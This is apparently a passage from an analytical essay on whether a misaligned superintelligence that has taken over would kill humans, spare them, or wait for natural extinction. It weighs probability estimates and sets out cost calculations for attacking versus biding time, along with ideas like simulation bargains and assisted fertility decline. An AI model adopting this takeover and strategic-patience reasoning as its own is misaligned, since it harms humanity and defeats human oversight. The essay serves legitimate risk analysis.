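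Soares also doubts that an AI which cared slightly about people would care in the right way. He accepts that if it devoted even a trillionth of its resources to people's wishes, in precisely the right way, it might give them an enjoyable future. But it might grant wishes literally, so that only the most careful people survived. It might let a teenager commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it might not let the baby grow up. Soares thinks there are so many ways of caring about weaker creatures that an AI would probably end up with one that was no better for us than death. On this view, even slight care of the right kind is nearly as hard to produce as full alignment, because most of the difficulty is in getting the right kind.

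Christiano replies that ordinary consideration is not so hard. He argues that if you were trying to help some creatures and they hated what you were doing, you would try something else, and you wouldn't need a complete theory of their good to learn that they would rather not die. He adds that humans evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them so. Even if deliberate efforts to align an AI fail, he argues, that doesn't show it will have no kindness.

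I find Christiano more convincing about survival, because leaving people alone takes much less understanding than fulfilling their deepest wishes. Soares's worry applies better to the kind of life they would have. He moved a little in this direction during the exchange, saying that an AI might keep people around and warp them to suit its tastes, though he committed only to a chance of at least one in 1,000.

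### What an AI might prefer to living humans

An AI could have a preference for something like humans and satisfy it without keeping any humans alive. Herring gull chicks peck at their parents' bills to get food, but they peck even more eagerly at a thin red rod with white bands, because the rod has more of what triggers the pecking. Similarly, an AI that learned about people from text might most enjoy looking after an artificial process that produced ideal text, and have no further use for people.

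Reflection could have the same effect if the AI came to prefer better people it could create. Christiano answers that few humans reason like this. Someone who loves a dog doesn't usually want to replace it with a more lovable one. But nobody knows whether an AI would form this kind of attachment.

Whether an AI would keep humans alive also depends on whether its care for them grows with its resources. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, with perhaps 100 billion stars. An AI might prefer a world with humans to one without them and still think a galaxy was too much to give up. Greenblatt's small motive is one strong enough that the AI would give up the necessary share of its resources, however much that share contained.

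A reader of Redwood Research's notes gives a numerical example. An AI counts each human it kills as a loss of 1, each star it uses itself as a gain of 1,000, and each star it gives to humans as a gain of 10. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. It would therefore spare them if doing so meant losing fewer than eight million stars, but it would never voluntarily give them a star. If sparing them meant losing a whole galaxy, it would kill them.

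### Care left over from training

The simplest reason an AI might spare people is that its training left it with some concern for them. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, James Miller (2023), an economist at Smith College, asks readers to imagine an AI that could gain a negligible advantage by sacrificing countless cute cats. He argues that anyone who doubts the AI would sacrifice them must think that training on the internet can give an AI values nobody deliberately put there.

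But an AI can know that people love cats without loving them itself. Miller also warns that an AI with a more human mind might be more inclined to make people suffer than a paperclip maximizer, which would have no interest in torture. He isn't sure whether an AI with a 99% chance of exterminating humanity and a 1% chance of helping it flourish is preferable to one with a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of extermination and a 1% chance of causing suffering.

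The reader with the star example puts only a 1% chance on an AI sparing people because of preferences it acquired in training. This reader argues that if training had made the AI really care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. That is a reason to lower the estimate, but 1% seems too low. An AI might have to give up nearly everything it wanted to avoid seizing power, but might have to give up only a billionth of it to spare people afterwards. Similarly, many human thieves would steal a car but wouldn't run over a pedestrian to get home a second sooner.

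### Workers and trading partners

People sometimes hope that an AI would keep humans because it could trade with them. They may cite the principle of comparative advantage, according to which two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
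|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia saves one hour by making extra buns and trading 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. But if it could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields, conquest would be the better option for Freedonia. The principle doesn't account for this because it only compares trading with leaving each other alone.

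An AI would have reason to keep humans for their work, as people kept horses before cars, only if that work was worth more than the resources needed to keep them alive. The power used to keep one person alive in a shelter could run about 1,000 minds on computers as efficient as a brain, so a human worker would have to be more useful to the AI than all of those minds together. That is unlikely once the AI has enough robots.

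Miller has a better argument, which doesn't require humans to be productive. Suppose several superintelligences trade with each other and none is sure how strong it will be in future. If they rob humans because humans are weak, they set a precedent for robbing whichever of them is weakest later. They might therefore respect everyone's property, including ours. Miller cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that people don't murder rich pensioners for their money. This is partly because of morality, but also because everyone who benefits from markets benefits from secure property. Miller adds that prices carry information about what resources are worth, so even very clever AIs might want to preserve markets.

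Miller quotes Yudkowsky's reply that 20 superintelligences would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. They could check that a promise was sincere by examining each other's code, which humans could not do. Miller takes this seriously enough to suggest that if humans can't learn to read AIs' minds, it might be safer if AIs couldn't read each other's either. He also concedes that a single AI might eliminate its rivals, or that AIs might run markets without us.

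History partly supports Yudkowsky here. European powers often recognised each other's claims in the Americas while taking land from the people who lived there. This worked because everyone could see who was European, and AIs could tell themselves apart from humans even more easily. Miller's argument also requires several AIs of uncertain strength, but an arms race between such AIs could kill everyone. He cautiously puts humanity's chance of survival at 10% to 40%, and thinks our best hope is that unaligned AIs will find it practical to preserve us.

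### Knowledge about evolved minds

A superintelligence that expected to meet aliens might want to know how evolved species think, fight and bargain. Humans would be the only technological species it could study directly. Shulman complains that Soares's essay leaves out people's possible value to science, and to an AI with resources to spare, this might easily be worth more than a billionth of them.

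Research wouldn't require eight billion people, though. A few thousand might be enough, and the AI could keep them in conditions that suited its experiments. It might not need living people at all. Miller describes AIs that simulate many civilisations about to build a superintelligence, to prepare for the kinds of AI they might meet in space. An AI that could do this could also learn a lot from recordings and brain scans.

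The stronger version of the argument is that an AI might keep people alive because it is unsure whether it will later find a use for them. If it destroyed the only human civilisation, it could not get the original back. But detailed scans would preserve much of the same information, so this is a better reason to keep records of people than to keep them alive.

### Aliens who might pay

Aliens might also care about humans and be willing to pay for them. An AI that expected to meet such aliens could save some people, or scans of their brains, and sell them millions of years later. Soares and Yudkowsky treat this as a real possibility. Soares stresses that the kindness would come from the aliens, and that the AI would be selling something it had stolen.

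The aliens would have to want humans in particular, and the sceptical reader of Redwood Research's notes doubts that many would. An alien who valued happy lives could create a trillion happy beings elsewhere instead of buying back eight billion humans. A stored scan might also satisfy the buyer, and then the AI would have no reason to keep anyone alive in the meantime. Greenblatt replies that a patient AI would gain little by storing people instead, since most of what it gives up in either case is the short delay while it gathers them up before its industry kills them.

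Aliens could also intervene by force. Miller's deliberately pessimistic guesses are a 10% chance that aliens are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop an AI from exterminating us, and a 50% chance that they would do so without exterminating us themselves. Multiplied together, these give a 2.5% chance of rescue. Miller takes seriously the idea that some objects seen by the US Navy are extraterrestrial. Readers who don't will want a much lower estimate of the chance that aliens are nearby.

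### The chance of being watched

An AI might spare people because it suspected that its world was a simulation and that someone outside was judging its behaviour. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this old idea into a concrete plan:

1. Humans succeed in building an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI.
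3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, they watch what it does.
4. If it leaves people free and makes itself permanently unwilling to harm them, they give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI in the real world would have to wonder whether it was in one of the simulations. It would have to commit to sparing humans early, before it became clever enough to tell whether it was in a simulation. It could then conquer the rest of the universe.

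Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in such a simulation. If the AI loses one planet by sparing people in the real world and gains ten by sparing them in a simulation, then sparing them is a gain on average when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 9%. *Alignment by default*, a post on the same theme, similarly argues that even a low probability of being in a simulation could make sparing humans worthwhile, because the AI would give up so little.

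But an AI would probably lose more than one planet by sparing people, because its main loss is likely to come from delay. If it could reach a billion galaxies and the delay lost it a billionth of them, it would lose a galaxy, and ten planets would be far too little to make up for that. At a *p* of 9%, the simulators would have to offer about ten galaxies. If they also had a billion galaxies, they could offer this to a few AIs, but not to an unlimited number. Matolcsi's bargain would take far fewer resources with an AI that mainly wanted to survive, since the simulators could simply promise not to turn it off.

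Soares objects that an AI has no particular reason to expect its simulators to reward kindness. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a species like ours would have at least as good a motive as anyone else to simulate this moment in history. Hostile AIs might also run simulations, as in Miller's scenario, but they would only make a reward less likely, unless they punished kindness. The plan depends on people far in the future keeping a promise that nobody can enforce now. Matolcsi wrote his essay partly to give a future AI evidence that some people intend to keep that promise.

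### Bargains with distant agents

Two agents who can never communicate might still reach a bargain if each can predict what the other would do. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade. For example, two players in separate rooms might each have a perfect simulation of the other. Each could then decide to cooperate only if the simulation showed that the other would cooperate on the same terms.

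In the relevant version, humans who aligned AI somewhere else, perhaps in another branch of a quantum multiverse, would give some of their resources to the goals of an AI that took over here. In return, that AI would spare the humans it had defeated. Matolcsi regards his simulation plan as basically the same thing, so counting both in full would overstate humanity's chances.

A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it may contain many minds that reason much as the AI does. The AI could treat its own decision to be kind as evidence that those minds would also be kind, perhaps to things it cared about. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to simulate anyone else.

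Soares thinks people misunderstand the theory behind such bargains. An agent accepts them only to get more of what it wants, and only if the other side's behaviour depends on its own. He imagines playing against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock will cooperate whatever you do, so you lose nothing by cheating it. He thinks humans who release an AI they don't understand are in much the same position as the rock, because they would have released the AI even if it were going to betray them.

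That objection applies to humans who try to bargain with the AI they have just built, but not to successful humans elsewhere, who could understand a defeated or simulated AI well enough to give it resources only if it kept its side of the bargain. Soares separately objects that such humans may be too rare to rely on. If you put humanity's chance of success at 20%, that number may only reflect your ignorance of an outcome that is already nearly fixed. If success from here required 75 coin flips to go the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and the survivors would hardly have the resources to provide a single star for all the others.

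Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and questions counting only the branches that split off now. Humans in a branch that diverged 200 years ago might have handled AI much better and might still want to help us. A bargain between branches could work like insurance. Each civilisation would promise to contribute if it succeeds, because it doesn't yet know whether it will. A reckless civilisation would have to contribute more, as a smoker pays more for health insurance.

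Soares also suspects that the successful humans would find better uses for their resources. Greenblatt replies that only a tiny fraction of them would need to pay. Both may be right, since most people might decline and a few might still save us. Whether the AI would accept this kind of reasoning seems least certain. Greenblatt admits that this isn't obvious, though when a reader asked about the source of his optimism about small motives, he guessed that about 60% came from trade of all kinds and 40% from the AI's own care.

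### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give a probability for each step from slight motives to human deaths. All of the figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. For industrial growth, he reasons as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
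3. There is a 30% chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of what the AIs care about. This lowers the 20% in the second step to about 15%.
4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly, which makes survival a little more likely again.

This is how Greenblatt gets his 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, which includes the 15% chance that it kills everyone. The 15% matches the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, though he doesn't say he got it that way.

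Greenblatt gives three conditions under which a small motive to keep people alive would fail. The AI might be impatient, it might be in an industrial race in which sparing people would use up a substantial share of its resources, or it might want people to survive but never get round to saving them. Companies show how the third could happen. A billionth of $100 billion in revenue is $100, and no large company reliably spends $100 on each thing its managers would mildly like to happen. An AI that was already reorganising a planet might be better at attending to such details, and Greenblatt thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely.

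A small motive would also do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes he considers. An AI might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. It might also kill people during a takeover to improve its chances of winning or keeping power. He thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, depending partly on how weak the AI was and whether it needed human allies.

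| Cause of death | Chance that a large fraction die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if growth does not cause extinction | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, and Greenblatt gives the total chance of extinction as about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so his expected death toll is about half of all people. This figure averages outcomes that range from few deaths to extinction.

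These numbers are all guesses, because nobody has observed a takeover and no experiment shows how often a superintelligence would have a small motive to spare people. The calculation is useful mainly because it lets readers see which guess they disagree with.

### Two rival estimates

The sceptical reader of Redwood Research's notes disagrees with the first guess, Greenblatt's 85% chance that the AIs have a motive to spare anyone. This reader gives 1% to care left over from training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches and 5% to 10% to aliens, and can't put the total above 10% to 15%. That raises the chance that the AIs have no such motive from 15% to at least 85%. Industrial growth alone would then make extinction very likely, unless the AIs chose not to expand. The reader and Greenblatt agree about most of the argument, so nearly all of the difference between their conclusions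 comes from this estimate, which neither can test.

Another commenter thinks a partial massacre is unlikely, and expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. Without assuming a takeover, the commenter gives a 29% chance that humanity dies out or that only a tiny fraction survive as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The commenter says this means that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That is correct if none of the 63% involves a takeover and about half of humanity dies in the middle cases, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 89%. The figure would be lower if some takeovers killed almost no one. The 29% is also not comparable with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction, because it includes cases where some people survive.

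The commenter argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans start to boil, and that an AI strong enough to beat them would then have little reason to stop halfway. The comment also compares a takeover to an airliner crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. But passengers are all in the same cabin when it crashes, while humanity is spread over a planet. An AI that had already won could also stop killing at any point, and even a very small reason to keep some people alive might be enough to make it stop.

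## Waiting for natural extinction

An AI that wanted a world without people could wait for asteroids, volcanoes or falling birth rates to cause human extinction. Waiting would avoid the risks of an attack, but it might take a very long time, and how much the delay mattered to the AI would depend on its patience.

### How long natural disasters would take

Humanity has never gone extinct, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long the species has survived to limit how high the natural risk could be. If natural causes have the same small chance μ of ending humanity every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were one in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be *e*⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million, so the risk is almost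 certainly lower than that.

A yearly extinction risk of one in 14,000 would have given our ancestors about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so it is a very safe upper limit. A risk of one in 87,000 would have given them a one-in-ten chance, which makes it a reasonable limit. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the reasonable limit falls to one in 870,000.

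If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, the average wait is one divided by that risk. Extinction has an even chance of happening within about 69% of the average wait.

| Survival so far | Highest yearly risk | Confidence in the limit | Shortest average wait | Even chance of extinction after at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | Near certainty | 14,000 years | 10,000 years |
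| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | Modest | 87,000 years | 60,000 years |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | Modest | 870,000 years | 600,000 years |

These are minimum waits, because they are calculated from the highest extinction risks that fit the evidence. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the giant lava flows that geologists link to mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

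Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used several models to test the objection that our long survival might just be luck, because only a species with a long history could develop science and ask the question. In the simplest one, correcting for this at most doubles the upper limits on the extinction rate. In a very dangerous world, the survivors would mostly be those who developed science unusually early, so they would look back on a short history. The objection holds only if science takes a nearly fixed time to appear. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became common in Europe.

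A more serious limitation is that the record covers only dangers our ancestors also faced. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, reports a caution by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the one-in-870,000 figure does not account for the fragility of modern civilisation. People who relied on a superintelligence's machines for food might starve after an eruption that hunter-gatherers could have survived, if the AI did nothing to help.

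But an AI with factories on Earth would have its own reasons to deflect a large asteroid, which would also protect people. It would also want to take away humanity's nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones, so if the AI disarmed people for its own safety, it would also make their extinction less likely.

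### How long low birth rates would take

A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women have *b* children on average, each generation is *b*/2.1 times as large as the one before. With 30 years to a generation, 8.2 billion people would fall to *N* after

*t* = 30 × ln(8.2 × 10⁹ / *N*) / ln(2.1 / *b*) years.

| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Time until 1,000 people remain |
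|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | About 1,400 years |
| 1.2 | 57% | About 850 years |
| 1.0 | 48% | About 640 years |
| 0.5 | 24% | About 330 years |
| 0 | No next generation | About 120 years until the last person dies |

The cut-off of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary, but a different one would not change the wait much. *Living on the edge*, a study of why the Neanderthals died out, treats a population below 5,000 as already lost. In the simulations in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, inbreeding as severe as that seen in modern humans endangered only groups that began with 50 people. At 1.5 children per woman, a cut-off of 5,000 would shorten the wait by about 140 years, and a cut-off of 50 would lengthen it by about 270.

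The table starts the decline too soon, because the world's population is still growing. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) followed United Nations forecasts for each country up to 2100, then assumed that fertility everywhere would gradually move towards a chosen level. If that level was 1.2 children per woman, roughly East Asia's today, the world would have a billion people in 2340 and half a billion in 2380. If the population kept halving every 40 years, it would reach 1,000 around the year 3140, about 1,100 years from now instead of 850. Spears and colleagues warn that such models aren't designed for very small populations, so the last few centuries of that calculation are especially uncertain.

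Chance matters more once few people are left. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* that a family line starting from one woman needs an average of about 2.7 children per woman to have any chance of lasting indefinitely, because some women have no children and some generations are all boys or all girls. This threshold applies to a single line, not to humanity. In one of their simulations with 2.1 children per woman, six of 100 lines survived and kept growing. A community of 500 women whose children could marry each other would have far better odds than any single line.

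### Why low fertility may not last

There is good evidence that low fertility can persist for decades. About two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement. Spears and colleagues point to 27 countries where the average number of children per woman fell below 1.9 for some group of women born since 1950. The average has not returned to two in any of them. They also cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

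Extinction at 1.5 children per woman would take 47 generations, though, and every group would have to die out. Suppose 1% of people belong to communities that average 2.5 children per woman and the other 99% average 1.5. If the children all stay in the group they were born into, the two groups are equal in size after about 270 years. The total population falls to a low of around 750 million soon afterwards and then rises.

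This result depends on the children staying in the community. A community with 2.5 children per woman grows only if it keeps more than 84% of them, because the replacement rate, 2.1, is 84% of 2.5. In developed countries, people from large families tend to have only slightly more children than others. According to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, each extra sibling is associated with about 4% higher fertility. Someone with three more siblings than average could therefore expect about 1.7 children where others have 1.5, which is still below replacement. Spears and colleagues cite research that finds the link between parents' and children's family sizes too weak to raise overall fertility by much.

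Inherited differences in the desire for children could still matter over a thousand years. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* discusses the idea that people inherit some of this desire genetically. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists the hypothesis that human psychology hasn't adapted to modern contraception, which separates sex from reproduction. If both are right, wanting children for their own sake might slowly become more common, because people who don't want them leave fewer descendants.

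The causes of low fertility might also weaken as the population shrinks. Contraceptives, universities and office careers all depend on a large modern economy, and a few million scattered people might not be able to keep one running. An AI could run the economy for them, but then the AI would be encouraging the decline.

A recovery in fertility at almost any point would prevent natural extinction, and it might come after the AI had already waited a thousand years. In the projections by Spears and colleagues, if fertility starts rising towards replacement in 2125, the population eventually settles at around eight billion. If the rise starts 50 years later, the population could settle at between two and four billion.

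### What the delay would cost a patient AI

The universe's expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are continually becoming permanently unreachable. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the farthest point that anything leaving Earth now could ever affect at 16.5 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by about one light year every year. Since a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the reachable region loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of its volume a year. This is roughly one part in five billion, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. The proportion is much the same for slower spacecraft, down to 2% of the speed of light.

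The table shows how much the AI would lose by postponing all its expansion into space. The last column is for an AI that values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | Loss at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | A quarter of one | 0.08% |
| A century | 1 in 50 million | 300 | 63% |
| 640 years (1.0 children per woman) | 1 in 8 million | 1,900 | 99.8% |
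| 1,400 years (1.5 children per woman) | 1 in 3.6 million | 4,200 | 99.9999% |
| 87,000 years (natural disasters) | 1 in 57,000 | 260,000 | Practically everything |
| 870,000 years (natural disasters) | 1 in 5,700 | 2.6 million | Practically everything |

These shares are small. Ord, writing about human civilisation, sees little reason to rush, since a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a safe departure by even one part in five billion. By the same standard, an AI with no discount rate should prefer a 1,400-year wait to an attack with more than a one-in-3.6-million chance of losing everything.

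But the AI would do even better to spare people and leave Earth. Redwood Research expects that keeping humans alive would delay an AI by less than a month. A 1,400-year wait would be about 17,000 times as long as a one-month delay, and the AI would gain only the Earth. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and that thousands of stars drop out of reach every second. A patient AI that wanted as many stars as possible would therefore lose more by waiting one second than it could gain by inheriting the whole solar system.

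The AI could also expand into space while it waited. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that starting to settle the entire reachable universe would be fairly simple for a civilisation that already spanned the stars. An AI at that stage could set off for other galaxies even if people still lived on Earth.

Ord's figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it doesn't, the AI would lose fewer galaxies by waiting, but it would still lose some starlight. The Sun has about five billion years of ordinary burning left, so each year uses up about one part in five billion of its remaining light.

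### What it would cost an impatient one

Delay matters far more if the AI discounts the future by just 1% a year. A month's delay then matters about 50 million times as much as the galaxies lost during it. The AI should be willing to run a one-in-1,200 risk of losing everything to save a month, and a 63% risk to save a century. Waiting for people to die out would be a very poor option for such an AI, because getting the Earth in 640 years would be worth less than a five-hundredth of what getting it today is worth.

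An impatient AI would also care very little about distant galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away, and at a discount rate of 1% a year, anything that takes 2.5 million years to arrive is worth almost nothing. Nearly everything such an AI wants is on the Earth or nearby planets, so leaving the Earth to its inhabitants would mean giving up a much larger share of what it cares about than it would for a patient AI. Impatience therefore makes an AI less willing to spare people, as well as less willing to wait for them to die out.

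An AI's discount rate could be almost anything, since training on tasks that last hours or days may do little to shape how it weighs a reward a thousand years away. Even at 0.001% a year, a 1,400-year wait would reduce the value of everything the AI could gain by 1.4%, about 50,000 times the loss from the galaxies it would miss by waiting.

### Assisted decline

An AI could shorten the wait by encouraging people to have fewer children, or to have none and let the last generation live out its life.

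Persuasion would be the gentlest method. The AI might offer everyone a comfortable life, absorbing entertainment and companions more attentive than any spouse. Spears and colleagues expect the alternatives to having a child to keep improving in almost every country, even without an AI trying to improve them. But persuasion would have to work on everyone. If it failed with one woman in 1,000, and her daughters were just as hard to persuade, the decline would stop with several million people left.

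A disease that made people infertile would be faster, but like a deadly one, it would have trouble reaching isolated communities. People would also notice within a year or two that no babies were being born. They would then have decades to find out why, while most of them were still fit enough to fight. An AI that people could still threaten would be foolish to give them all the same grievance and that much time to act on it.

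Human control could also decline before human numbers do. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions lose their practical reasons to look after people, and people's losses of influence reinforce each other. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and voters with less influence find it harder to tax those companies.

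No AI has to plan any of this, and people might choose each step because it makes them richer or safer. An AI that did want humans out of the way would find the process convenient to encourage, since it could leave nobody able to object to anything. People with trustworthy AI advisers might see the danger early and protect their position by law. That would be harder if countries that kept humans in charge fell behind countries that didn't.

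Gradual disempowerment need not lead to natural extinction, however. People without power could go on having children as long as they could get food and somewhere to live. If they died out because machines had outbid them for land and electricity, the cause would be industrial growth, as in the starvation story told by Critch and Tsimerman. The slow loss of control makes extinction easier to bring about, but extinction would still need another cause.

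An AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to choose assisted decline over a massacre, unless a massacre was risky. An AI with a rule against killing might choose decline, and so might one that cared about people now alive but gave no weight to people not yet born. The latter might protect the last generation for a century, give its members excellent lives and see nothing wrong with there being no next generation. Training could plausibly produce such an AI, because the people who train AI systems and talk to them are all alive now.

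### Strategic patience

In his essay on a rogue superintelligence, Yampolskiy notes that biologists and economists often treat the ability to defer gratification as a sign of intelligence. He thinks AI risk researchers have paid too much attention to sudden takeovers and too little to patient ones.

An AI that waits before attacking defers gratification, giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. The later reward is larger because the attack becomes more likely to succeed. But the benefit of waiting shrinks as the AI grows stronger. Suppose an attack today would have a 10% chance of failing, and this chance halves every two years. Each year of waiting then removes about 30% of the remaining risk. The AI should keep waiting only while the reduction in risk over the next year is worth more than what it would lose by waiting that year.

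If the AI loses only galaxies by waiting, it should wait about 55 years. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that people discover its plans and stop it, it should wait about ten years. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, it should wait less than four years. These numbers are invented, but they show why an immortal and perfectly patient AI might wait for decades, as Yampolskiy suggests, but have no reason to wait for a thousand years. After those 55 years, the chance of failure would be below one in a billion, and waiting longer would hardly reduce it.

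But his argument doesn't support waiting for natural extinction, because an AI that people can no longer resist gets no larger reward for letting them die out than for killing them.

### An AI that grows while it waits

An AI would be very unlikely to stay idle for a thousand years. If it expanded its industry on Earth while it waited, the waste heat would kill people long before low birth rates did. To keep the added heat below a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs for 1,400 years, energy use could grow from today's level by an average of no more than about 0.45% a year. For a wait of 87,000 years, the limit would be 0.007%.

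An AI that ignored these limits would cause human extinction as a by-product. To observe them, it would have to give up growth so that people could live, and an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to do that. This is a strong objection to the idea that an indifferent AI would wait for humanity to die out.

A few kinds of AI could avoid this dilemma. One with modest aims might never need much industry, so it could leave humanity alone, whether or not it eventually outlived humanity. But such an AI would gain very little from human extinction, so it would be odd to say it was waiting for humanity to die out.

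Another AI might move into space and leave the Earth as it was. People would go on living here until a disaster or too few births drove them extinct. To them, this could look the same as the AI waiting for them to die out. But an AI indifferent to people would come back to use the planet and its sunlight as soon as it had machines to spare. To stay away for 87,000 years, it would need at least a slight preference for leaving people alone, or some other reason to avoid the Earth.

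The third kind is an AI that wants people gone but will not kill them. Russell's climate system becomes one when its designers forbid it to kill. It then has reason to limit its industry, since overheating the planet would kill people, and to welcome every fall in the birth rate. This seems the most stable form of real waiting. But the AI would want to speed up the decline, so natural extinction would soon become assisted decline.

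### Killing, waiting and sparing at three stages

The trade-offs change as an AI becomes less dependent on humans and harder for them to defeat. A simple formula can show how:

Expected loss = *F* + *H* + *D* + *V*

Each term is a share of everything the AI could otherwise obtain.

- *F* is the chance that an attack fails and the AI loses everything. It applies only to killing.
- *H* is the chance that people who are left alive stop the AI or build a rival that does. It applies to waiting and to sparing.
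- *D* is the loss from delay and from any resources the AI sets aside for people.
- *V* is how much the AI minds the end of humanity. It applies to killing and to waiting, and it is zero for an indifferent AI.

In the table, *V* is zero and the AI has no discount rate. Waiting means the AI holds back its growth for 1,400 years, while sparing means it keeps people alive and grows elsewhere. The values are illustrative, and each cell shows only the largest term.

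| Stage | Killing | Waiting | Sparing | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI depends on humans | *F* = 90% | *H* = 50% | *H* = 20% | The risk of a failed attack |
| The AI can fight humans | *F* = 10% | *H* = 30% | *H* = 20% | The human threat |
| The AI is far beyond humans | *F* = 1 in a trillion | *D* = 1 in 3.6 million | *D* = 1 in a billion | Any value it places on humans |

At the first stage, killing everyone would be close to suicide for the AI, for the reasons Heninger gives about power stations and chip factories. Its best option is to live with people and accept some risk that they will shut it down. Waiting for humanity to die out is worse than sparing it because an AI that limits its own growth stays vulnerable for longer.

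At the second stage, an attack looks better than peace because the 10% chance that it fails (*F*) is lower than the 20% chance that the AI is stopped during peace (*H*). The AI would prefer to leave people alone only if it valued humanity at more than a tenth of everything it could obtain. But *F* would be about the same for an attack that disarmed people and let them live, so this is mainly a reason to take over rather than to exterminate people. If *H* were only 5%, the AI would do better to keep the peace and grow stronger.

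At the third stage the dangers have almost vanished, so the outcome depends on whether the AI cares even slightly about humanity, which Christiano and Soares disagree about. The AI spares everyone if it values humanity at more than about a billionth of its resources. With a 1% discount rate and a month's delay, the threshold for *V* would be about 0.08%, nearly a million times as high.

Waiting never ranks first in the table. It ranks above killing at the first stage but always below sparing, because an AI that waits has to tolerate people for centuries and also pause its own projects. Waiting can rank above sparing for an AI that dislikes people but will not kill them. If the AI paused its projects for 1,400 years, waiting would be worthwhile only if it would give up more than one part in 3.6 million of its resources to be rid of people. If it could stop all births, the wait would shrink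 to 120 years and the threshold to about one part in 40 million. If it expanded into space while it waited, even a very faint dislike would be enough.

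## Why it matters which course an AI would take

A massacre and a thousand-year decline would both end with no people on Earth. Whether one is much worse than the other depends on whether you object mainly to how humanity ends or to the fact that it ends.

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct. The difference is like that between dying and being dead, in that someone can fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing. *Unpicking Extinction*, an overview of what people think about the end of humanity, notes that people discussing AI risk don't often make this distinction.

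Torres sorts ethical views about extinction into three groups. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, so it would not be bad if nobody suffered or died early. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, because the world loses all future people, or things that depend on people, such as science, music and friendship. On a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct would be better than carrying on, usually because human life contains too much suffering or damages nature too much. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing anyone to bring extinction about.

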